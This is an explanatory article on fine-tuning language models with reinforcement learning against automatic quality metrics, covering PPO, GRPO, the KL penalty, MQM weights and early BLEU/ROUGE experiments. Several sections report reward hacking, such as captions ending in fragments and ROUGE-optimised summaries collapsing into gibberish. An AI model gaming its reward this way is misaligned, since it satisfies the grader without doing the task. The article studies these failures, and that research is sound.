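# Training Language Models on Automatic Text-Quality Scores with Reinforcement Learning

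## What does it mean to train a language model on an automatic quality score?

Training on automatic quality scores is a form of fine-tuning, which adjusts a language model that can already write. The model produces text, a program grades it, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) makes highly graded text more likely. Researchers developed the method for machine translation and summarisation, and developers have since extended it to long answers, essays and stories.

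Suppose a model has to translate the German sentence "Der Arzt riet ihr, das Medikament nicht mehr zu nehmen." It writes four English versions, and a program scores each from 0 to 100.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| The doctor advised her to stop taking the medicine. | 84 |
| The doctor advised her to take the medicine no longer. | 72 |
| The doctor advised her to not take anymore the medicine. | 68 |
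| The doctor advised her not to take too much medicine. | 56 |

The training software then changes the model's weights slightly to make the first version more probable and the last one less probable. It repeats this for thousands of sentences. The scores above are invented, but the set-up is ordinary. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) also had their models write four answers to every prompt.

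A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing the next step is called a policy, so the policy here is the language model being trained. The program that grades its output is an automatic metric. Some metrics, such as the older BLEU and ROUGE, count the word sequences that the output shares with a reference, which is a good answer usually written by a person. Other metrics are reference-free and need only the source and the output, which translation researchers call quality estimation. Many newer metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings. Others are LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to grade. The translation system in the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) was trained on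 an LLM judge's scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness. The reward is the number that training tries to increase, and it can be one metric's score or, as in that system, several scores combined.

### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

The more familiar way to teach a model to write is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example texts. For a prompt $x$ and a reference $y^*$ of $T$ tokens, SFT minimises

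$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $y^*_{<t}$ for the reference up to the token before position $t$. In plain terms, the software shows the model the correct beginning of the text and raises the probability of the correct next token, at every position in turn.

When a trained model is used, it continues from the text it has written itself, not from a correct beginning. If that text contains a mistake, the model is working from a kind of text that its training never included. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch exposure bias and warned that errors quickly accumulate. An earlier fix fed the model some of its own words during training but kept the reference's next word as the target.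 They showed that this target can be wrong. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the target for the next position is "walk" a second time.

SFT also ties the model to one wording. If the reference says "medicine", the loss treats "medication" as an error, even though a translator could have chosen either. SFT also assumes that the reference is good enough to copy, which is less certain than it was. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined human annotations from WMT, the yearly machine-translation conference whose organisers have people rate competing systems. The human reference did not rank first in any of the three language pairs annotated in 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of reference segments with at least one marked error ranged from 19% to 87%, depending on the language pair. Such errors also make a metric's scores less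 reliable if it compares the output with the reference.

Li and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained a model to copy reference answers, with reinforcement learning, which used the same references to grade the model's own answers. The grader was PrefBERT, a small model they had trained to rate answers against a reference. On a five-point scale, with GPT-4 as the judge, a three-billion-parameter model scored 3.59 before training, 2.59 after SFT, and 3.98 after reinforcement learning on PrefBERT's scores. The gap probably overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning. SFT ran for three passes over the data at ten times the learning rate used for reinforcement learning, which ran for one pass. Part of the reference set also came from a Reddit forum, whose answers GPT-4 may not rate highly.

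### From a score to an update

Reinforcement learning replaces the copying loss with an objective about the model's own output:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right].$$

This is the expected reward: the average score $r$ over prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and texts $y$ that the current policy writes. Maximising it runs into a technical obstacle. Neural networks learn by following gradients, and a text's score has no gradient with respect to the weights, because it jumps whenever one token replaces another. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ranzato and colleagues took from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams, gets round this with a line of calculus. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

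$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right].$$

Reinforcement learning takes the gradient of the model's own output probabilities, which vary smoothly with its parameters, and uses the score only to multiply that gradient. The score can therefore come from any metric, even one that is crude or whose workings are opaque.

As it stands the rule is noisy. All four scores in the example are positive, so a single draw of the worst translation would make that translation more likely. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of the score to expect for this prompt:

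$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \big(r(x,y) - b\big) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\right].$$

The difference $r - b$ is the advantage. The update makes the tokens of that text more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. Subtracting the baseline removes much of the random variation in the update between sampled texts. It does not change the update's average direction, because a policy's probabilities always sum to one.

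The SFT update follows the same formula, except that the reference replaces the sampled text and the advantage is fixed at 1. SFT normally comes first because reinforcement learning depends on the model's own samples. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words or more and sentences of ten to thirty words, a model that writes at random almost never produces anything worth reinforcing. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge from such a start.

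**PPO.** It is tempting to use one batch of scored texts for several updates in a row. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that this often produces destructively large changes to the policy, and their method, PPO, limits them. Let $\rho_t$ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the text. PPO maximises

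$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\right],$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage at token $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Once a good token has become 20% more likely, or a bad one 20% less likely, the formula offers nothing for pushing further on that batch. If an update has moved a token the wrong way, the clip does not apply and the formula still pulls it back. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run 1, training without the clip averaged −0.39 and training with it 0.82.

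The limit is proportional to a token's probability, so it restricts rare tokens more than common ones. As *DAPO* (2025), a paper on training models for mathematics, points out, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive stops, whereas the cap for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. Rare tokens therefore gain probability slowly, and the outputs in a group can become nearly identical. To counter this, *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2.

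**GRPO.** PPO still needs an advantage for every token, and the usual way to get one is to train a second network, about as large as the policy, that predicts the reward to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper scheme called Group Relative Policy Optimization, and *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes a growing body of translation work that uses it. The policy writes a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, and the group supplies the baseline:

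$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

GRPO calculates an output's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the output's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It assigns this advantage to every token in the output and uses PPO's clipped objective.

For the four translations, the mean of 84, 72, 68 and 56 is 70. The differences from it are 14, 2, −2 and −14, their squares average 100, and the standard deviation is 10. Dividing the differences by 10 gives advantages of +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Some software divides the sum of the squares by $G-1$ instead of $G$. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. With only four outputs, using $G-1$ shrinks the largest advantage from 1.4 to about 1.2. Groups are often bigger, with 16 outputs in *DAPO* and 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

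Dividing by the standard deviation can make small score differences count as much as large ones, which matters particularly for text metrics. Had the four scores been 70.7, 70.1, 69.9 and 69.3, the advantages would again have been +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. This spread of 1.4 points may be only noise in the metric, but it produces as large an update as a real difference in quality would. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses this bias towards prompts with little variation and describes a proposal to drop the division. Dropping it also has a drawback, because it gives less weight to hard prompts on which only a few attempts succeeded. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

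**The KL penalty.** A last term ties the policy to the model it started from. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on the modified reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Text that has become much more probable than it was at the start has to earn the difference in score; a token whose probability has doubled costs about $0.69\beta$. Averaged over the policy's own output, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the term. It keeps the outputs varied, it preserves coherence that the reward does not measure, and it holds the policy within the range of texts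 for which the reward is valid. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the loss and leaves the reward as it is.

Some recent systems drop the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *DAPO* argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway, and its reward comes from a rule that checks whether the final answer is right. This argument applies poorly to writing, because a quality metric only estimates quality, and its estimates are least trustworthy for texts unlike the ones its designers tested it on.

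### How much text one score covers

Feedback can apply to a token, a span of words, a sentence or a whole text. A token-level reward scores each token separately. An error span is a stretch of words marked as faulty, usually with a severity rating. A sequence-level reward is a single score for the complete output, which is a sentence in much translation work and may be several pages in essay writing.

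The longer the output, the less a sequence-level reward reveals about each word. If a 500-word essay beats its group's average despite containing a false sentence, GRPO raises the probability of every token in the essay, including those in the false sentence. Over enough essays, this error should average out, since false sentences will appear more often in low-scoring texts. But each essay provides only one score for hundreds of word choices, and working out which of them raised or lowered it is the problem of credit assignment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes a resulting imbalance in the usual implementation, where the KL penalty applies at every token but the quality score applies only at the end of the text.

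The original GRPO formula also gives less weight to each token in a longer output, because it averages over the tokens of each output before averaging over outputs. A token in a 500-token answer carries a tenth of the weight of a token in a 50-token answer with the same advantage. According to *DAPO*, this left gibberish and repetition in very long outputs largely unpenalized, so its system weights all tokens equally.

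Even for a single sentence, one score leaves out a lot of information about quality. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two translations that both score 70, although one has several small errors throughout and the other has major errors that could stop a reader from understanding the text. A policy that receives only the score of 70 for each gets no information about what to change in either translation.

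*DeepSeekMath* tried an intermediate level for mathematics, with a score after each step of a solution. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If three steps score +1, −2 and +0.5, the tokens in them receive −0.5, −1.5 and +0.5. The faulty second step receives the heaviest penalty, but the sound first step is also penalised for the error that followed it. Ramos and colleagues warn that the automatic error labels used for finer feedback are noisy, and somebody also has to decide how heavily to penalise each kind of error.

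Translation has a widely used answer to that last question, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe it as a typology of errors plus a scoring model that turns the marked errors into a number. The version that most metric research follows comes from Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators read each segment in the context of its document, highlighted up to five errors, and gave each a category and a severity. The weights were these:

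| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (segment too garbled to mark individual errors) | 25 |
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor, punctuation only | 0.1 |
| Neutral (a matter of taste) | 0 |

A lower total is better. In the example at the start, "to not take anymore the medicine" would probably add 1 point for awkward grammar, and "not to take too much medicine" 5 points for changing what the doctor said.

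The weights are conventions that vary between schemes. The MQM guidance page *Preliminary Stage* has a critical level above major, with a default multiplier of 25. The translation company Unbabel, whose annotators supplied the ratings for *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), counts a critical error as 10. *LQM* (2026) keeps 25 for critical errors but adjusts for length. A translation starts at 100 and loses its penalty points per hundred words, down to a minimum of 0. One major and two minor errors give a score of 65 in a 20-word sentence and 93 in a 100-word passage. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart, not because it reflected how much an error troubles readers. That is a reasonable way to choose weights for evaluation, but when the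 weights become a reward, they also set the rate at which the policy can trade one kind of error for another. Under this scheme, a policy that removes six minor errors and introduces one major error, such as a reversal of meaning, increases its reward.

Human annotators are far too slow to supply a reward during training. Learned metrics such as xCOMET made MQM usable there by predicting the error spans and severities automatically.

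### Why a metric is only a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes evaluation metrics as proxies for human judgement. Developers validate these metrics by checking how well the scores agree with human ratings of existing texts. That agreement may not hold for the texts that training produces, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of writing that no one has rated. Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Training past the point where a higher score goes with better text is called over-optimisation.

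A metric can also miss some kinds of error from the start. Kim and colleagues replaced the names in clean references with other names, then used metrics to score the same translation against both versions. Even the two most robust metrics, MetricX-24 and xCOMET, gave the translation a higher score against the reference with the wrong names in 23% and 27% of cases. Because the experiment changed the references rather than the translations, it does not measure how often a metric would fail to penalize a wrong name in a policy's own translation, but it does suggest that the reward for getting names right is unreliable.

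Training on human preferences uses the same machinery with a different source for the reward. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of a text and asked for the best. They then fitted a reward model, a network that gives each text a number $r$, so that the probability of a person choosing option $b$ came out as

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

The researchers then trained the language model using PPO with the KL penalty. They chose this method for tasks in which they considered programmed rewards "poor proxies for our true goals".

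Automatic metrics and reward models trained on human preferences differ less than they may seem to. Many learned metrics are also based on human ratings, and a reward model only approximates the judgments of people, who are sometimes hurried and often disagree. Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with one another on only about 60% of four-way comparisons, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Their summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some of the people comparing summaries treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

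An existing metric needs no new human labels, whereas the summarisation models took 60,000 human comparisons. But those comparisons could cover the texts that the policy was currently producing. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting them as the policy changed, and retrained the reward model 19 times. On Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries 71% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model had learned only from the starting model's output. An existing metric has the same limitation as that second reward model, or a worse one, because the ratings behind it are usually of text from other systems.

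## Did early training on BLEU and ROUGE improve the text?

BLEU and ROUGE, the first metrics widely used as rewards, count the word sequences a text shares with a reference text and do not use human ratings. Between 2015 and 2017, several groups trained models on these kinds of counts, and the scores nearly always rose. Three of the groups also asked people to read the results. Readers preferred the trained models' text in one study, saw no difference in another, and found it much worse in the third.

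### How the two metrics count

BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, starts with the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference. It repeats the count for sequences of two, three and four words, which gives four precisions, $p_1$ to $p_4$, and combines them:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

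Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. Without the brevity penalty $BP$, a system could score well by writing only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference.

Suppose the reference is "The doctor advised her to stop taking the medicine", which has nine words, and the output leaves out "taking". All eight words of the output match, as do 6 of its 7 word pairs, 4 of its 6 three-word sequences and 3 of its 5 four-word sequences. The fourth root of $1 \times \frac{6}{7} \times \frac{4}{6} \times \frac{3}{5}$ is 0.765, and the brevity penalty is $e^{1-9/8}$, or 0.882. Multiplying the two gives a BLEU score of 0.675, usually written as 67.5. The table adds two other outputs.

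| Output | Matches (1, 2, 3, 4 words) | Penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor advised her to stop the medicine | 8/8, 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 | 0.88 | 67.5 |
| The doctor advised her to start taking the medicine | 8/9, 6/8, 4/7, 2/6 | 1 | 59.7 |
| Her doctor told her to come off the drug | 4/9, 1/8, 0/7, 0/6 | 1 | 0 |

The second output reverses the doctor's advice but loses only about eight points. The third is a fair translation but scores zero, because BLEU multiplies the precisions together and one of them is zero. BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where scoring errors on single sentences matter less. A reward has to be computed for each sentence separately, so researchers who train on BLEU either smooth the zero precisions or change the formula.

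ROUGE was developed for summarisation and emphasises recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. The first output in the table contains 6 of the reference's 8 pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Many papers report an F1 score, which balances recall against precision.

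### The first experiments

Ranzato and colleagues could not train a randomly initialized model with REINFORCE, so their method, MIXER, introduces it gradually. The model first learns from references through supervised training. MIXER then uses reinforcement learning for the last two or three words of each sentence and keeps the supervised loss for the words before them. It extends the reinforcement learning portion in stages until it covers the whole sentence. The model receives a reward only at the end of the sentence, though later work also scored partial sentences with BLEU to give feedback on each word.

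Compared with supervised training, MIXER raised BLEU from 17.7 to 20.7 on German-English translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 on image captions. On headlines it raised ROUGE-2 from 13.0 to 16.2. But the headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the supervised model's 8.2. This may be partly because BLEU penalizes extra words and ROUGE-2 recall does not. Ranzato and colleagues published sample outputs but collected no human ratings. In one sample, the article warns that Greece risks bankruptcy if it does not take radical measures, and MIXER's headline says as fact that Greece "does not take radical measures".

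The best early evidence that readers benefit comes from Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*. Their method samples up to 100 candidate translations of a sentence, adds the reference, and minimises the average loss over this set:

$$\sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\Delta(y, y^*), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} P(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

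The loss $\Delta$ is the negative of a smoothed sentence-level BLEU. With three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83. Shen and colleagues set the exponent $\alpha$ to 0.005, so a candidate a million times more likely than another gets only 1.07 times the weight. The model learns from improbable candidates almost as much as from probable ones.

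On Chinese-English test sets, minimum risk training added up to 7.2 BLEU points. Two evaluators then compared translations of 100 sentences without knowing which system had produced which. One preferred the minimum risk model's version for 54 sentences and the supervised model's for 22, and the other preferred them for 53 and 25. The preference is clear, but the sample was small and the starting model was weak. In the paper's example, the supervised model had dropped the "two senate" aides from a list of delegates and written "chinese" twice. A model with such faults can improve a lot by training on a crude metric, because restoring missing words raises the word overlap and also helps the reader. The BLEU gains on English-French and English-German were only about 1.5 points, and the evaluators did not rate those translations.

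Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, started from a much better model. They replaced BLEU with a variant, GLEU, which pools all sequences of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. In the table above, the fair translation that scored 0 on BLEU gets 0.17 on GLEU, while the reversed advice still gets 0.67. They kept a small amount of the supervised loss in the objective and combined eight trained models into one system. On English-French, reinforcement learning raised that system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters, who scored 500 sentences from 0 to 6, gave it 4.44, against 4.46 without reinforcement learning.

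Wu and colleagues suggested that they may have tested too few sentences, that the gain may have been too small for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match quality. An older phrase-based system had a BLEU of 37.0 and a human score of 3.87. If human scores rose steadily with BLEU from there, the extra 0.81 BLEU should have added roughly 0.14 to the human score, a difference that might well not show up in ratings of 500 sentences. The result therefore does not prove that the translations were no better, but because of it the team left reinforcement learning out of its tests on production data.

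### Captions and summaries: learning the metric's gaps

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) uses the model's own output as the baseline. For each image, the model writes one caption by sampling and another by always taking the most probable word. The advantage is the sampled caption's score minus the other caption's score, so training encourages only captions that score higher than the one the model would normally write. The reward is CIDEr, a captioning metric that, like BLEU and ROUGE, counts shared word sequences but gives more weight to distinctive ones.

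CIDEr rose from 90.9 to 106.3, and BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, another overlap metric, rose with it. These gains are not independent evidence of better captions, because all four metrics compare wording with the same human captions. When Rennie and colleagues trained on METEOR instead of CIDEr, METEOR rose but the other three fell below their starting values.

They ran no human evaluation, but reported that all their captioning systems looked about equally good on ordinary test images. They saw clearer improvements on pictures of objects in odd places, where their best system correctly described a blue boat beside a building. They also found an early case of reward hacking. At first the metric did not count the marker that ends a sentence as a word, and the model received reward for captions that ended in fragments such as "with a" and "and a". CIDEr's existing safeguards against gaming did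 not prevent this. Counting the end marker as a word fixed the problem.

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used the same self-critical method on news articles, with ROUGE-L as the reward. For 100 articles, five readers rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
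| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest scores wrote the worst summaries. Its account of a motor race trailed off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps", followed by a few stray words and full stops. That summary had a ROUGE-1 of 50.0, while the supervised model's readable version had 41.6. The fragments probably scored well because short common words match something in most references and ROUGE-L does not require complete sentences. ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward, since summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

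Adding the supervised loss back made the summaries readable again and kept about half of the ROUGE-1 gain. The supervised loss favours text that resembles human writing, and the KL penalty later served a similar purpose. Neither measures factual accuracy, and the combined model's summary of the same race wrongly described Jenson Button as the team mate of a driver from a rival team.

### Did the reward do the work?

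A higher score after training does not show that the model learned from the score. Some of the captions that Rennie and colleagues printed suggest that training also made the models assign higher probabilities to the words they chose. For the picture of the boat, the best supervised system gave the words of its top caption an average probability of about 0.29. After training on CIDEr, the average was 0.82. A weaker model's average rose from 0.37 to 0.69, and its new caption was "a statue of a man on a bike with a building".

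*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) argued that this sharpening might account for much of the improvement in translation. A policy learns only from tokens it samples, and it mostly samples tokens that are already likely. Without a baseline, training raises the probability of any sample with a BLEU score above zero, even a poor one, so tokens that were already likely gain most often.

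Training on BLEU raised a German-English model's BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. Training with a constant reward of 1 for every output, which carries no information about quality, raised it to 30.72. In theory, a constant reward has no effect on average, but a short run can still make likely tokens more likely. These tokens are drawn often and gain a little probability each time. Drawing an unlikely token would take back much more of that gain at once, but this seldom happens in a short run.

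Choshen and colleagues also simulated the choice of a single word. Even with a perfectly reliable reward, REINFORCE made the best token the most probable one within 100,000 steps only if that token had started in second place. When their real translation model did not rank the reference's word first, it ranked that word fourth or lower about half the time. These results suggest that reinforcement learning can help a model choose a word it already ranks near the top, but can hardly teach it one it ranks much lower.

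Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the experiment had left the model too little to learn. They trained on subtitles of talks, starting either from a model already trained on those subtitles or from one trained on other kinds of text. No method improved the first model by much more than half a BLEU point, and the constant reward didn't improve it at all. The second model started at 20.35 BLEU, and its results varied widely between methods.

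| Training in the unfamiliar domain | BLEU | Rise in the top token's probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | 20.35 | 115 |
| BLEU reward | 22.62 | 89 |
| BLEU reward with a baseline | 24.53 | 95 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 27.08 | 104 |
| Supervised training on the references | 29.38 | 25 |

The constant reward sharpened the model most but did not improve it, which is hard to reconcile with sharpening being the main cause of the gains. Findings on the baseline also conflict. Choshen and colleagues found that subtracting a baseline from the reward stopped their model from learning, and took this as a sign that the reward was not causing the gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer, however, gained almost two points by subtracting one. GRPO has a baseline built in, so a model trained with it would learn nothing from a constant reward.

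The reply convincingly shows that the reward steers training when the model has something left to learn. The warning about close calls still applies to a model that is already near its limit on the task. Supervised training also did best in the unfamiliar domain, so a developer who had good references and wanted a high BLEU score had little reason to use reinforcement learning. Neither paper shows whether readers benefited, because both measured translation quality only with automatic metrics.

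### ROUGE against a model of human preferences

If training on ROUGE made the summarisers worse, the cause could have been the metric itself or hard optimisation of any score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared ROUGE with a reward model that they had trained on about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries. They drew many summaries of each Reddit post from a supervised model, kept the one that scored highest on each measure, and asked people to judge it. This selection did not change the model's weights, so quirks of reinforcement learning cannot explain the outcome.

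People preferred the summaries the reward model picked. Picking by ROUGE helped less, and its benefit peaked with fewer candidates. ROUGE also became less informative as the writing improved. It agreed with the human judges on about 57% of comparisons between the supervised model's summaries, but on only about 50%, the rate expected by chance, for summaries from the policy trained on human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Böhm and colleagues trained one policy on ROUGE and another on a reward learned from only 2,500 human ratings of news summaries. People preferred the policy trained on the learned reward.

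Overlap metrics could work as rewards if something else kept the text natural. In 2022 Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues released RL4LMs, an open-source library for this kind of training, with the paper *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* They tried a range of metrics as rewards on several writing tasks, and training on many of the individual metrics improved on supervised training while the text stayed natural. Without the KL penalty, models learned to score highly with poor text. The penalty holds the policy close to the starting model, so that model had to be competent at the task. When it wasn't, as in describing a table in a sentence, the penalty pulled the policy towards nonsense, and the policy learned to repeat parts of its input. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand reduced the problem.

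By then many researchers had begun to replace word counts with metrics meant to capture meaning. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) rewarded a summary when a question-answering system could use it to answer questions about the article. Human raters found the resulting summaries significantly more relevant, although their ROUGE scores improved little. In translation, *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used newer metrics for minimum risk training, including BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings. Unlike word counts, learned metrics can detect that "come off the drug" means "stop taking the medicine". BLEU returned as a reward in 2025, but learned metrics had replaced it in most translation work.

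## Which automatic scores make usable rewards?

Developers can choose a reward from neural metrics trained on human ratings, small scorers for long answers, large language models prompted to grade, and older word-overlap metrics. These differ in how much compute they use, whether they need a reference text, and which faults they miss. Researchers built most of them to compare finished systems, and a metric that does this well can still be a poor reward for training a single model.

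### Metrics trained on human ratings

COMET is a widely used family of translation metrics that predict the rating a person would give a translation. Rei, Stewart and colleagues introduced it in *COMET* (2020), and *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes its parts. A pretrained multilingual network turns each token of the source, the translation and the reference into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. A pooling layer merges the vectors of each text into one, and a smaller network turns the resulting three vectors into a score. Training adjusts the weights until the scores come close to human judgements. Rei and colleagues trained separate versions on overall ratings, MQM annotations and the amount of editing a person needed to correct each translation. Overall ratings remain the most plentiful training data, according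 to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024).

CometKiwi works the same way as COMET but needs no reference translation. This widens the choice of training data. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also used a reference-free reward in *GRRM*, so they could pair Chinese sentences with new target languages such as German. Gehrmann notes that reference-free metrics still trail reference-based ones in general evaluation. That may matter less for training, because GRPO compares translations of the same sentence, and *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that reference-free metrics were often as good as reference-based ones, or better, at telling such translations apart.

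xCOMET, the metric that predicts error spans, belongs to the same family. MetricX is Google's learned metric, and *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) presents a more recent version. Both can run without a reference, as xCOMET and MetricX-24 did in *Feedback as an Interface* (2026).

PrefBERT, the scorer that Li and colleagues built for long answers, applies the same idea outside translation. It joins the reference and the model's answer into one input, which a network with 150 million parameters turns into a vector $h$. The score is

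$$\hat{r} = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned weights and the function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training data consisted of about 19,000 answers with ratings from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues rescaled each rating $s$ to $(s-1)/4$, so that a 4 became 0.75, and minimised the squared difference between score and rating. PrefBERT receives the reference but not the question, so it relies on the reference to show what a good answer should contain.

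Learned metrics inherit the gaps in the ratings they are trained on. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that reference-free translation metrics predict more errors as a text gets longer, even when the text has no errors, and that learned metrics tend to favour the shorter of two comparable translations. It traced the problem in MetricX-24 to training data with too few long, error-free examples. A policy trained on such a score might gain reward by leaving out content. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites evidence that reference-free metrics favour literal translations of idioms, which are often wrong.

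### LLM judges and rubrics

An LLM judge needs a prompt that describes good text but no ratings to train on, and it can work with or without a reference. The main drawback is cost, because the judge must score every output in every GRPO group. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), with GPT-5 as the judge, used about 120 million tokens for a run of only 80 training steps, which covered maths, code, translation and conversation. Smaller set-ups can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on judging by Gemini 3 Flash for a run of 50 steps with about 320 training prompts.

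Judge models have biases too. Models trained on GPT-5's scores wrote about 30% more text than models trained partly on rule-based rewards. On one translation test, training Qwen3-8B on GPT-5's scores raised its GPT-5 rating from 84.0 to 89.8, while its score on a version of BLEU barely changed, from 28.5 to 28.3. GPT-5 supplied both the reward and the final rating, so the gain may partly reflect its biases.

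A rubric splits the judgement into separate questions. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, and criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for a desirable property and negative for an undesirable one. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion holds and to 0 if it doesn't. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

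Suppose a rubric for a medical answer assigns 5 to stating the correct dose, 3 to naming the side effects and −2 to citing an invented source. An answer earns 2 points for avoiding invented sources, so one that gives the correct dose but omits the side effects and cites no invented source scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. Adding an invented source would lower the score to 0.5.

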